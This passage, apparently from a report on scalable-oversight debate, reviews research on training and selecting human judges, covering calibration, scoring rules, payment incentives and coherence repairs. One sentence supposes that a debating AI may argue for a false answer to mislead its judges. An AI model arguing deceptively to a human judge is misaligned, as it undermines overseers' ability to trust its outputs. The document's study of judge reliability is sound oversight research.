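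In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Don Moore and colleagues found that forecasters were overconfident by only about three percentage points overall, and that training reduced this further. These forecasters had volunteered to spend months forecasting, so paid debate judges may start out less well calibrated.

Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2014 that the training had improved resolution as well as calibration. Lowering everyone's confidence by the same amount cannot improve resolution, just as correcting Judge B's probabilities did not. The forecasters must therefore have learned more than to be less confident, perhaps how to find better evidence about the events.

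### Lower confidence or better self-knowledge

Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The online course takes three to four hours and combines several kinds of feedback with exercises. In one exercise, people choose between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and winning $1,000 on a wheel whose chance of paying out equals their stated confidence. If they prefer the wheel, they should lower their confidence. In another, they assume that their answer is wrong and explain why.

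Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions comparing the populations of two cities and said how confident they were in each answer. For each of 20 cities, they also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained its population. They were overconfident about the ranges at first, and training substantially improved their calibration. They were already underconfident on the true-or-false questions, and training made them more so.

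After training, the analysts were still overconfident by at least 14 percentage points on the ranges and underconfident by at least 12 on the true-or-false questions. Because these errors largely offset each other, average overconfidence across both tasks fell from 21 points to 1, which made the analysts look almost perfectly calibrated.

The analysts seem to have become less confident in general, rather than better at sensing when they were right. If they had become better at this, they should have become more confident on the true-or-false questions and less confident about the ranges. Analysts who improved most on one task were no more likely to improve on the other, although both tasks drew on knowledge of city populations.

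The course may have encouraged this. It warned people that they would probably be overconfident and told them to start with extremely wide ranges. The study had no untrained comparison group, so taking a second test may also have had some effect, though practice at taking tests would not obviously make people less confident in both kinds of answer.

This distinction matters for debate. Suppose a judge gives 0.8 to subclaims of two kinds, of which 70% and 90% are true. With better self-knowledge, the judge would say 0.7 for the first kind and 0.9 for the second. A judge who has learned only to be less confident might say 0.7 for both, which is correct for the first kind but 0.2 too low for the second. The squared gap between the estimate and the share of true subclaims, averaged over the two kinds, would then double from 0.01 to 0.02. If the training tested only the first kind, the judge would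 appear perfectly calibrated.

Friedman's two-minute warning to security officials had a similar effect, since most of its benefit came from more cautious answers.

### How far training transfers

People trained on one kind of question do not always improve on others. In *Training for calibration*, the gains carried over modestly to several related tasks but not at all to two others.

Some of the benefit can last for months. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) compared 15 of the people they had trained three to twelve months earlier with 12 untrained people and eight researchers who had studied calibration, including themselves. Everyone answered 500 questions about populations, distances and historical dates.

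| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Overconfidence | +0.06 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Calibration error | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

All eight researchers were underconfident, and their calibration error was about as large as the untrained group's. They knew that most people are overconfident and had overcorrected.

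The trained group had the best calibration, but this may have been luck, because their confidence responded only weakly to the difficulty of the questions. When easier questions raised their accuracy by ten percentage points, their confidence rose by only about three. The ratio of the rise in confidence to the rise in accuracy, called sensitivity to difficulty, would ideally be 1. The trained group's was 0.30, no better than the untrained group's.

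Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that trained people would be neither overconfident nor underconfident on a test where they got 63% right. For untrained people the figure was 78%. The actual test and the questions used in training were both close to the 63% level of difficulty for the trained group. If the pattern continued on easier questions, at 85% correct the trained group would be underconfident by about 15 percentage points and the untrained group by about four. Training on hard questions could therefore make people less well calibrated on easy ones.

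The researchers' higher sensitivity is more encouraging, but its cause is hard to determine. They may have learned from studying other people's errors, or people with better judgment may have chosen this field.

Because of these limits, Joseph Kadane and Lichtenstein suggested in 1982 that efforts to train people in calibration may be misplaced. The later Good Judgment results suggest that this was too pessimistic for forecasting, where even short training helped people with many different questions. But that training covered how to research and reason about events as well as how to use probabilities.

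### Training judges of subclaims

Debate judges work under conditions more like those of intelligence analysts than those of bridge players. They rarely learn whether a subclaim was true, and consecutive subclaims may concern subjects as different as the number of patients who left a trial and a statistical method.

Even with complete outcome feedback, judges would learn slowly about their calibration on near-certain subclaims. A judge who gives 0.99 to subclaims that are true 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of seeing no errors in the first 20 independent results. A calibration curve based on hundreds of judgments would show this overconfidence sooner than the judge's own experience would.

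When organisers don't know the true answer, they could tell judges which debater won or what other judges decided. This feedback would be quick and clear, but it would train judges to predict verdicts. If most judges share a mistake, anyone who learns from their verdicts will learn to make it too.

Practice subclaims with known answers avoid that problem, but they help only if the training transfers to real debates. Organisers could check this by training judges on some kinds of subclaim and testing them on others. The test should include kinds on which judges were underconfident before training, because judges who have only learned to lower their estimates would do worse on those. Organisers would also need to repeat the test as the debaters improve and make different subclaims.

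Judges should get separate feedback on each kind of subclaim. The judge described earlier who gave 0.8 to every subclaim was underconfident about patients who left and overconfident about statistics. This judge's overall calibration curve would show no need for change, but separate curves would show which probabilities to raise and which to lower.

Practice also takes far longer with subclaims than with quiz questions. At two minutes per subclaim, one round of 200 takes nearly seven hours. Judges may not need many rounds, however, if the finding that most of the gain comes right after the first round holds for subclaims.

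If training mainly teaches people to adjust their numbers, organisers could make the same adjustment with a formula, as in the earlier correction of Judge B's probabilities. The formula would need records of past judgments but no training sessions, and it would depend as much as training does on new subclaims resembling old ones. Using both could overcorrect. If Judge B learns to say 0.8 instead of 0.9, a formula based on the old answers may lower the new ones again, so organisers would have to re-estimate the formula after training.

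Some people may need neither feedback nor training. About a third of the participants in *Training for calibration* already used probabilities well on some tasks before their first session.

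## Numeracy, thinking style and other personal differences

If some people already use probabilities well, organisers could recruit them as judges instead of training everyone. Psychologists have tried to predict who will judge well from tests of ability and thinking style, but these tests predict accuracy weakly and calibration even less reliably. A person's record on similar questions is a better guide, but only once it is long enough.

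### What the tests ask

| Test | What it measures | Typical item |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | Reasoning with numbers and chances | In 50 throws of a five-sided die, how many will show 1, 3 or 5 on average? (30) |
| Cognitive reflection | Resisting an easy but wrong answer | The bat-and-ball puzzle (5 cents) |
| Fluid intelligence | Finding patterns without special knowledge | What comes next: 2, 5, 11, 23? (47) |
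| Actively open-minded thinking | Willingness to weigh evidence against one's own views | Should people consider evidence that contradicts their opinions? |
| Need for cognition | Enjoyment of mental effort | Do you prefer complex problems to simple ones? |

Many fluid intelligence tests use matrix puzzles, in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. Questionnaires on open-mindedness and need for cognition have no right answers. People describe themselves, so a job candidate can give the answers that look best.

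### Accuracy in forecasting tournaments

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, tested 743 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project and compared the results with their forecasts of up to 199 world events. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, did the same for 326 volunteers in a later tournament. Both teams adjusted for the difficulty of the questions that each person chose. In this table, positive correlations mean that people with higher scores made more accurate forecasts:

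| | Mellers and colleagues | Himmelstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix puzzles | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Cognitive reflection | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Numeracy | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Need for cognition | not tested | 0.17 |
| Political knowledge | 0.18 to 0.20 | 0.11 |

These correlations are weak. If a trait correlates with accuracy at 0.2, the person with more of the trait will be the better forecaster in about 56% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

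The tests might be better at separating good forecasters from poor ones in a more varied group, where scores would differ more. The volunteers in the first study did about as well on cognitive reflection as students at MIT, and at least 86% of them got each of the three numeracy questions right.

The traits also overlap, so some add little once the others are known. Mellers and colleagues analyzed intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together, along with whether people had received training or worked in teams. Intelligence and political knowledge still predicted accuracy, but open-mindedness did not. Open-mindedness kept a small effect in a larger model that included how people worked. Himmelstein and colleagues found that education was the strongest personal predictor, followed by intelligence and then thinking style. Together, their personal measures explained only 14%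 of the differences in accuracy between forecasters.

The advantage of intelligence may shrink with practice. In the Good Judgment Project, the correlation between matrix puzzle scores and forecasting accuracy was 0.22 over the first 50 questions and 0.10 over the last 50.

Forecasters' behavior predicted their accuracy better than their traits did. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.49 with how often they updated a forecast and 0.30 with how long they thought before making one. But how often people updated made no difference to the accuracy of their first forecasts, so it is of little use for choosing judges who will rate each subclaim once.

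Tests that resemble the work itself look more promising. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, compared with about 10% for the three traits in the Good Judgment analysis. Sensitivity to base rates and skill at revising probabilities in light of evidence predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) also uses cognitive tests to find good forecasters without waiting for events to happen. Both concern forecasting, so organisers would have to check whether such tests also predict how well people judge subclaims.

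### Calibration and thinking style

Accuracy scores like these combine calibration with resolution, so they don't show who is well calibrated. There is less evidence on calibration alone, and most of it concerns open-mindedness and need for cognition.

*Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which open-minded people were less overconfident and people with a high need for cognition (those who enjoy mental effort) were more overconfident. For example, among 1,588 children aged 7 to 15, those who enjoyed mental effort were more confident in their abilities, regardless of how well they performed.

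Cau and Spano then ran two experiments. Participants read eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year, and said how confident they were. In the first experiment, 128 people made 20 predictions each. After each prediction, they learned whether they were right and whether their confidence had been appropriate. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than five percentage points for 116 participants, and only one was underconfident by that much. Neither trait made a detectable difference to accuracy or calibration.

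In the second experiment, 159 people made 20 predictions with the same feedback, saw a summary of their calibration and then made 20 more. One group worked alone throughout. Another answered each of the last 20 questions, saw an AI system's prediction and confidence, and could then change the answer. For the third group, the form of AI help depended on how well calibrated each person had been. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across five ranges of confidence:

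| | Alone | Own answer, then AI | Personalised AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, first 20 | 62% | 63% | 61% |
| Correct, last 20 | 60% | 70% | 67% |
| Calibration error, last 20 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Feedback alone did not help. Of the 53 people who worked alone, 42 were overconfident in the first half and 44 in the second. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's successful training used 200 questions a session, so 20 may have been too few.

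The people who saw the AI's answers improved largely by copying them. Those in the second group who had been overconfident gave the same final answer as the AI 88% of the time. When the AI was wrong, they were also wrong 86% of the time. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 questions, so someone who always copied it would have scored 75%.

In the last 20 questions, more open-minded people got 68% right, compared with 63% for the rest. Their calibration error was also lower (0.17 against 0.21), but that difference could have been due to chance. People with a high need for cognition were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than others. Both groups got about 65% right, but those with a high need for cognition thought they had got 72% right, while the others thought 66%.

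Open-minded people also agreed with the AI more often, 89% of the time compared with 79%, which may explain part of their higher accuracy. Agreeing more readily could be a weakness in a debate, where one of the AI systems may be arguing for a false answer. Organisers would need to test how open-minded people respond to misleading arguments before selecting judges for this trait.

### Is overconfidence a stable trait?

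Screening out overconfident people works only if those who are overconfident on one task are also overconfident on others. In one series of experiments, 381 baseball fans predicted the winners of ten games, solved ten matrix puzzles and guessed the weights of ten people in photographs. They then estimated their scores. How much a person overestimated their score on one task was only weakly related to how much they overestimated it on another (the average correlation was 0.12). The correlation for overplacement, the mistaken belief that one did better than others, was 0.10.

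Overprecision, or being too sure of one's beliefs, seemed much more stable, with a correlation of 0.68 between tasks. But the researchers measured it by how narrowly people expected other participants' scores to be spread, and people may simply fill in such a form in a similar way each time. A later experiment supports this doubt. In it, 242 people reported how sure they were of their own score in four ways: a rating scale, a bet, a range and a set of probabilities. Their answers correlated at only 0.11 on average, compared with 0.46 in a simulation of people with consistent beliefs and a similar amount of random error.

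Other researchers think overconfidence is a real trait but that ordinary tasks hide it, because differences in skill affect the results. Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, therefore developed a task in which people guess what is in pictures too blurred to recognise easily. Researchers from both sides later jointly tested 942 American adults on several tasks where scores seemed to depend on luck, as reported in *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*. People who were confident on one task tended to be confident on the others. One remaining objection is that asking about confidence in the same way on every task can make people look more consistent than they are.

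Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, acknowledge that single measures of overconfidence correlate only modestly with each other. When they combined many measures, they found a common core that was stable over short and long periods.

Overconfidence can be a real trait even if overestimation on one task correlates only weakly with overestimation on another. If the correlation between any two tasks is 0.12, the averages of two separate sets of 20 tasks would correlate at about 0.73. Some people may therefore be generally more overconfident than others, but organisers could not identify them with one short quiz.

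People can also be less overconfident because they are more accurate or because they are less confident. In the baseball experiment, open-minded people overestimated their puzzle scores less because they solved more puzzles, not because they gave lower estimates. Lawson and colleagues similarly found that traits linked to overconfidence were generally related either to confidence or to accuracy. Organisers should therefore look at both, since a more accurate judge is more useful than one who is only less confident.

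Age is not a useful basis for selecting estimators. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, found no link between age and overestimation or overplacement. Among the 183 adults in their first study, older people were slightly more certain of their judgments (a correlation of 0.16) but no more accurate. This pattern appeared when people stated probabilities but not when they gave ranges. Differences between men and women vary from task to task.

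### Selecting by past performance

Forecasting skill is more stable than overconfidence. Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters on the first 25 Good Judgment Project questions to close. The two groups still differed by about half a standard deviation on the remaining questions, which ran for most of two years.

Himmelstein and colleagues compared traits with past performance as predictors of accuracy. Traits were useful at the start, but past performance became the stronger predictor once about 20 of the tournament's questions had closed. Until 40 had closed, most of its predictive value came from how many forecasts people had made, not how accurate those forecasts were. The researchers then used performance on the first 60 questions to predict accuracy on the last 64.

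The last column of this table is calculated from the correlations, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. It shows how far above average the top tenth of candidates would later be, in standard deviations:

| Basis for selection | Correlation with later accuracy | Advantage of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | 0.22 | 0.4 |
| Past performance, simple average | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| Past performance, detailed model | 0.41 | 0.7 |
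| Detailed model and traits | 0.39 | 0.7 |

The detailed model accounted for when people made each forecast and how well each question separated good forecasters from poor ones. Adding traits did not improve the model.

A track record can take a long time to build. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) note that some tournaments can't pose a hundred or more questions and then wait months for the outcomes. Debate organisers can avoid the wait by using subclaims they already know to be true or false.

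The questions should resemble the real work. Forecasters who did well on one region or type of question tended to do well on others, but all their questions were about politics and economics. Someone who is good at spotting flaws in drug trials may not be good at checking computer programs.

### Why the best scores fall on a second test

People with the highest scores on a short test usually do worse on the next one, because high scores come partly from luck. This is called regression to the mean. If a score is the sum of a person's lasting ability and random error, then

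expected later score = average + reliability × (first score − average),

where reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between people.

Suppose a large group of candidates would get 70% of subclaims right on average in the long run, and that their individual long-run rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points. Organisers give everyone a test and hire the top tenth:

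| Length of test | Reliability | Average score of those hired | Their average on new subclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 subclaims | 0.19 | 90% | 74% |
| 200 subclaims | 0.71 | 80% | 77% |

People who score highest on the short test are better judges, but only by four points, rather than the 20 one would expect from their scores. Top scores on the longer test are lower, but it selects better judges.

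Luck distorts estimates of calibration in the same way. If the judges hired after the short test had been 80% confident on average, they would have looked underconfident by 10 points on that test. With the same confidence on new subclaims, they would be overconfident by six points.

For the same reason, 20 answers can't show whether a particular person is calibrated. Someone whose confidence and long-run accuracy are both 60% would fall outside Cau and Spano's five-point limit about half the time. Chance would produce about as many underconfident people as overconfident ones, so it can't explain why 116 people were overconfident and only one was underconfident. Organisers have to test their chosen judges again on new subclaims to find out how good they are.

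## Paying people for honest probabilities

Even a good judge may report a probability they don't believe, out of caution, haste or self-interest. Organisers can discourage this by paying for accuracy with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives honest reports the highest expected payment. In one prominent experiment, however, people reported less honestly once they saw how such a rule would pay them.

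### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Let *b* be the probability a judge believes and *q* the one the judge reports. The quadratic loss, which is the Brier score for a single subclaim, is (1 − *q*)² if the subclaim is true and *q*² if it is false. The judge therefore expects a loss of

*b*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *b*)*q*² = (*q* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

The last term does not depend on the report *q*, and the first is zero only when *q* equals the belief *b*. An honest report therefore gives the lowest expected loss, and any other report raises the expected loss by the square of its distance from the belief.

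The logarithmic rule pays ln *q* if the subclaim is true and ln(1 − *q*) if it is false. The derivative of the expected payment with respect to *q* is *b*/*q* − (1 − *b*)/(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is below *b* and negative when *q* is above *b*, so the best report is again *b*.

Some payment formulas that look reasonable give judges a reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose a judge reports probability *q* for a subclaim, and organisers pay *q* dollars if the subclaim is true and 1 − *q* dollars if it is false. A judge who believes the probability is 0.8 expects 68 cents from reporting 0.8 and 80 cents from reporting 1.

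Leonard Savage described the general form of proper rules in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a rigorous version. Take any convex function *G*, meaning one whose graph curves upward like a bowl, and let *G*′ be its slope. Then pay

- *G*(*q*) + (1 − *q*)*G*′(*q*) if the subclaim is true
- *G*(*q*) − *qG*′(*q*) if it is false.

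A judge who believes *b* and reports *q* expects a payment of *G*(*q*) + (*b* − *q*)*G*′(*q*), which is the height at *b* of the tangent to *G* at *q*. Because *G* is convex, the tangent never rises above it, so no report has a higher expected payment than *G*(*b*), the expected payment for reporting *b*. The quadratic rule, written as a payment of 1 minus the loss, comes from *G*(*b*) = 1 − *b*(1 − *b*), and the logarithmic rule comes from *G*(*b*) = *b* ln *b* + (1 − *b*) ln(1 − *b*).

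### How little a false report costs

A judge who believes 0.8 but reports 0.9 raises their expected quadratic loss from 0.16 to 0.17, which costs half a cent on a stake of 50 cents. Reporting 0.99 when the belief is 0.95, as in the earlier 20-step argument, costs less than a tenth of a cent. Under the logarithmic rule, the two false reports raise the expected loss by about the same amount (0.044 and 0.041).

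Another rule with the same maximum and minimum payment can't make the incentive stronger everywhere. Healy explains why in the lecture notes *ExpEcon Methods*. The expected payment a judge loses through a small misreport depends on how sharply *G* curves at the judge's belief. If payments must stay between 0 and 1, the slope of *G* can rise only from −1 to 1, which limits the total curvature. The quadratic rule spreads that curvature evenly, so any rule that penalizes misreports more near 1 must penalize them less somewhere else.

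### Reasons to misreport

The proof assumes that judges want the highest average payment and that nothing else depends on their answer. A risk-averse judge will accept a lower average payment to avoid a bad result. Under the quadratic rule with a one-dollar stake, a judge who believes 0.8 gets 96 cents if the subclaim is true and 36 cents if it is false. Reporting less than 0.8 narrows the gap between the two payments. If the judge values money by its square root, so that four dollars feel only twice as good as one, their best report is about 0.74.

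A judge may also care about the verdict. Someone who wants regulators to accept the drug can report 1 instead of 0.8 and lose only two cents on average, with 50 cents at stake. A bonus that small will not outweigh a real interest in the result.

Paying judges for related questions lets them hedge. Suppose a judge earns one bonus if the verdict on the drug is right and another for an accurate probability on study 17. A judge who votes that the drug works can report a low probability for study 17, which pays more when the verdict is likely to be wrong. Organisers can prevent this by paying for one answer drawn at random, so that the judge never receives both bonuses. Two experiments that Healy lists found little or no such hedging in the first place.

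Paying people for their beliefs can change what they do in other tasks, and *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) shows that random payment does not always prevent this. For example, if judges choose which subclaim to examine, the quadratic rule rewards them for choosing easy ones. On a one-dollar stake, an honest judge expects 95 cents from a subclaim believed at 0.95 and 75 cents from one believed at 0.5.

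A contest that gives a prize only for the best score rewards exaggeration. Suppose a hundred judges all believe 0.8 about one subclaim. If they all report 0.8, each has a 1% chance of winning. If one judge reports 0.9 instead, that judge will win outright if the subclaim is true, which the judge thinks is 80% likely. A leaderboard like the one in Michael and colleagues' debate experiment could create a mild version of this incentive.

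Adjusting scores for difficulty can also make a proper scoring rule improper. Gneiting and Raftery discuss skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast, such as the base rate, by the largest possible improvement. Skill scores are generally improper, although with the Brier score the gain from misreporting becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

### Paying in chances of a prize

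The binarized scoring rule is meant to remove the effect of risk aversion. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) developed the version economists now use, building on ideas from the 1960s and 1970s. The judge wins a fixed prize if the loss on the report is smaller than a random number, and otherwise gets a smaller prize or nothing. With quadratic loss and a random number between 0 and 1, a judge who reports probability *q* has a 1 − (1 − *q*)² chance of winning if the subclaim is true and a 1 − *q*² chance if it is false.

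A judge who believes a subclaim has a 0.8 probability of being true and reports 0.8 has a 96% chance of the prize if it is true and a 36% chance if it is false, or 84% overall. Reporting 0.7 changes these to 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. Only two payments are possible, so the judge can't opt for a safer, middling one. Anyone who prefers the larger payment therefore does best by maximising the chance of getting it, however much they dislike risk.

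This argument still assumes that people multiply their own 80% belief by the chances in the lottery. Healy describes the experimental evidence on that assumption as mostly negative, except in tests of scoring rules. In Hossain and Okui's experiment, reports were closer to the true probabilities under the binarized rule than under the quadratic one. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) got the same result in *Replication* when different people used each rule.

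### When payment details made reports less honest

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule on a task with a known correct answer. Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the chance that the computer would select the red one, for example three in ten. They then used a slider to report that chance, so a correct answer only required repeating the number on the screen.

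Each student did this in ten rounds, with a prize of $8 for the answers that counted for payment. Everyone read that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning. The groups, of about 60 students each, differed in what else they learned about the payment:

| Payment information | False reports | False reports when the chance was not 50% | Reports moved toward 50% when the chance was not 50% |
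|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| Rule described in words | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Chances of winning, with a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Chances of winning | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |

Showing students their chances of winning for each possible report nearly doubled the rate of false reports. Half of the students without payment information answered correctly in all ten rounds, compared with 15% of those who saw the chances. The false reports missed by about 17 percentage points on average, too much to be just slips of the slider. Another group started without the figures but, after each round, saw the chance of winning they had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

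Risk aversion did not predict who misreported. Some students explained that reporting 50% guarantees a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer selects. When the true chance is 80%, an honest report gives an 84% chance of the prize, nine percentage points more than reporting 50%.

To test the incentives alone, Danz and colleagues had 162 people choose among the same pairs of lotteries, with no mention of beliefs. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When the first lottery in each pair had a 20% chance of counting, about half chose a pair that was too close to even.

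The students also made harder guesses after seeing balls drawn from the urn. When the correct answer was well away from both 50% and certainty, students who saw the figures answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for students who didn't see them.

Such a distortion can change a study's conclusions. In another experiment, students estimated how likely they were to come first out of four in an adding contest. When students were not shown the payment figures, men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than those of women who had performed equally well. When they were shown the figures, the gap was four points and could have been due to chance.

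This pull toward 50% could also hide overconfidence in debate judges. Danz and colleagues estimate that when the true chance was 20% or 80%, the average report moved about 29% of the way to 50%, which turns 0.8 into 0.71. If claims that a judge believes are 80% likely turn out to be true 71% of the time, the judge's reports of 0.71 will look perfectly calibrated. A new payment screen could then make the judge look overconfident even though the judge's beliefs haven't changed.

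### Replies and conflicting results

Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, found much less misreporting. Students answered questions alone and in pairs, and the researchers read the pairs' chats for signs of deliberate distortion. When asked the chance of drawing red from a jar in which 12 of 20 balls were red, 97% of individuals who saw the binarized rule's figures answered correctly, compared with 92% of those who saw none. For a coin flip, 85% of those who saw the figures answered correctly, compared with 94% of those who didn't. Pairs using the binarized rule knowingly departed from a stated belief in only 8 of 671 answers.

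Healy and Kagel also tried an improper rule that pays *q* if the event happens and 1 − *q* if it doesn't, which rewards a report of 100% for the jar. About 90% of individuals still answered 60%. Many people apparently report what they believe even when lying pays better, so honest reports under a proper rule don't prove that its incentives caused the honesty.

Healy and Kagel ran an online version of the Pittsburgh task and found that the results were sensitive to the interface. They ask people not to call this a failed replication, because their version differed from the original in many ways, such as using a text box instead of a slider. Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull toward 50%, but this does not show that new participants would behave the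 same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned a new test with 140 people at a conference but ended up with eight.

Results from other recent studies conflict on whether payment helps. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found larger errors with the binarized rule than when people stated their beliefs without an incentive. The rule also took more time and effort. But in Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues' *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations* (2024), paying for accuracy made people work harder on their estimates of inflation. It reduced their upward bias by 3.4 percentage points and the disagreement among them by a third.

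One plausible reason for the difference is that thinking harder can improve an estimate of inflation, while people who are told the answer in an urn task have nothing to work out. Danz and colleagues' most honest group could win the same $8 as the others and differed only in not seeing the figures, so the result is not evidence against payment itself.

### Honest reports of mistaken beliefs

A perfect incentive gets judges to report what they believe, but it does not make their beliefs correct. Suppose a judge believes that each of a set of subclaims has a 0.9 probability of being true, when only 60% of them are. Reporting 0.9 produces an average quadratic loss of 0.33, while reporting 0.6 would produce 0.24. But the judge expects 0.9 to give the lowest loss. Most participants in the 1977 study of extreme odds accepted a bet that was bad for them, which suggests that they believed the odds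 they gave.

Payment can improve beliefs if it leads judges to investigate further. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021) point out in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* that all proper rules reward honesty but differ in how strongly they reward refining an estimate. Suppose spending ten minutes on study 17 would move a judge from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1. Under the quadratic rule, this raises the expected payment by 0.16 of the stake, or eight cents on 50 cents. If the judge values ten minutes at $5, the stake would have to be about $31 to make up for the time.

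### Paying debate judges

These results favour a fixed wage plus an accuracy bonus, with no extra prize for the top scorer. Organisers should exclude judges who have a stake in the verdict, because a small bonus will not keep them honest. Organisers can pay the bonus only on subclaims whose answers they know, and they need to mix these with the others so that judges can't save their effort for the paid ones.

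Judges should be told that honest reports maximize their expected payment, but they probably should not see the payment for every possible answer while they decide. Healy and Kagel likewise recommend explaining the payment only in the instructions.

Some researchers prefer a price list to the binarized rule. In each row of the list, the judge chooses between receiving $8 if the subclaim is true and a stated chance of receiving $8, which rises from 1% to 100% down the list. The row where the judge switches to the stated chance gives the judge's probability. One row is then drawn at random, and the judge is paid according to the choice made there. A false report leaves the judge with the worse option in some rows. Judges can see this more easily than they can work out the best report under a formula, and the argument for honesty does not require them to multiply probabilities. However, the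 price list gives only half as strong an incentive as the binarized rule.

Danz and colleagues suggest simpler questions with larger consequences for misreporting, such as whether a belief exceeds a cutoff. For a nearly certain step, organisers could offer a choice between $8 if the step is valid and a 97% chance of $8. A judge who gives the step a 0.95 probability of being valid but bets on it anyway loses 16 cents on average. Under the binarized rule, reporting 0.99 instead of 0.95 would cost that judge only about 1.3 cents. The choice shows only whether the judge's probability is above or below 0.97, but that may be enough to decide whether the step needs another check.

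## Correcting inconsistent sets of probabilities

A judge answering honestly may give a probability of 0.7 that study 17 is sound and, twenty minutes later, a probability of 0.5 that it is unsound. Organisers can tell that these answers are inconsistent without knowing anything about the study, because the two probabilities should sum to 1. They can also correct the two numbers in a way that is certain to improve their total Brier score.

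### What coherence requires

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability, so that a single probability distribution could produce all of its numbers. For a claim and its subclaims, the main rules are:

- A statement and its opposite add up to one: Pr(*A*) + Pr(not *A*) = 1.
- Two statements together are no likelier than either one alone: Pr(*A* and *B*) ≤ Pr(*A*).
- Two likely statements can't be too unlikely together: Pr(*A* and *B*) ≥ Pr(*A*) + Pr(*B*) − 1.
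- Conditional probabilities multiply: Pr(*A* and *B*) = Pr(*A*) × Pr(*B* | *A*).

People break these rules easily. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students for the chances of simple and combined weather events, and none of the students gave a coherent set of answers. Prover-estimator debate penalises an AI estimator for contradicting itself, but people's answers need to be corrected afterwards.

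### Finding the nearest coherent set

The usual correction starts by listing the rules that connect the judge's answers. Of all the sets of probabilities that obey those rules, it then selects the one with the smallest sum of squared changes from the original answers.

The answers 0.7 and 0.5 add up to 1.2, so they have to come down by 0.2 in total. Taking 0.1 from each gives 0.6 and 0.4, with squared changes of 0.02 in total. (Taking all 0.2 from one answer would double that.) The summed squared error falls whether or not the study is sound:

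| | Original answers (0.7 and 0.5) | Repaired answers (0.6 and 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Study 17 is sound | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Study 17 is unsound | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The same method works for subclaims that overlap. Suppose a judge gives 0.6 to "the trial assigned patients at random" and 0.8 to "the trial assigned patients at random and enough of them stayed". The second can't be more likely than the first, and the nearest coherent answers are 0.7 for both. If assignment was random but too few patients stayed, this correction reduces the total squared error from 0.80 to 0.58. In the other two possible cases, it reduces the error by 0.02.

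### Why the repair always helps

Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1970s that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a better total Brier score whichever claims turn out to be true. No other set is guaranteed to score better than a coherent one.

The reason is geometric. Treat a judge's *n* answers as a point in *n*-dimensional space. Each possible state of the facts is also a point, with a 1 for every true statement and a 0 for every false one. For study 17 and its opposite, the only possible points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent answers are the points on the straight line between them. In general, the coherent answers are all the weighted averages of the possible points. Together they form a convex shape, one without dents or holes. Moving from a point outside a convex shape to the nearest point in it brings you closer to every point in the shape, including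 the truth. The summed squared error is the squared distance to the truth, so it falls by at least the square of the distance moved.

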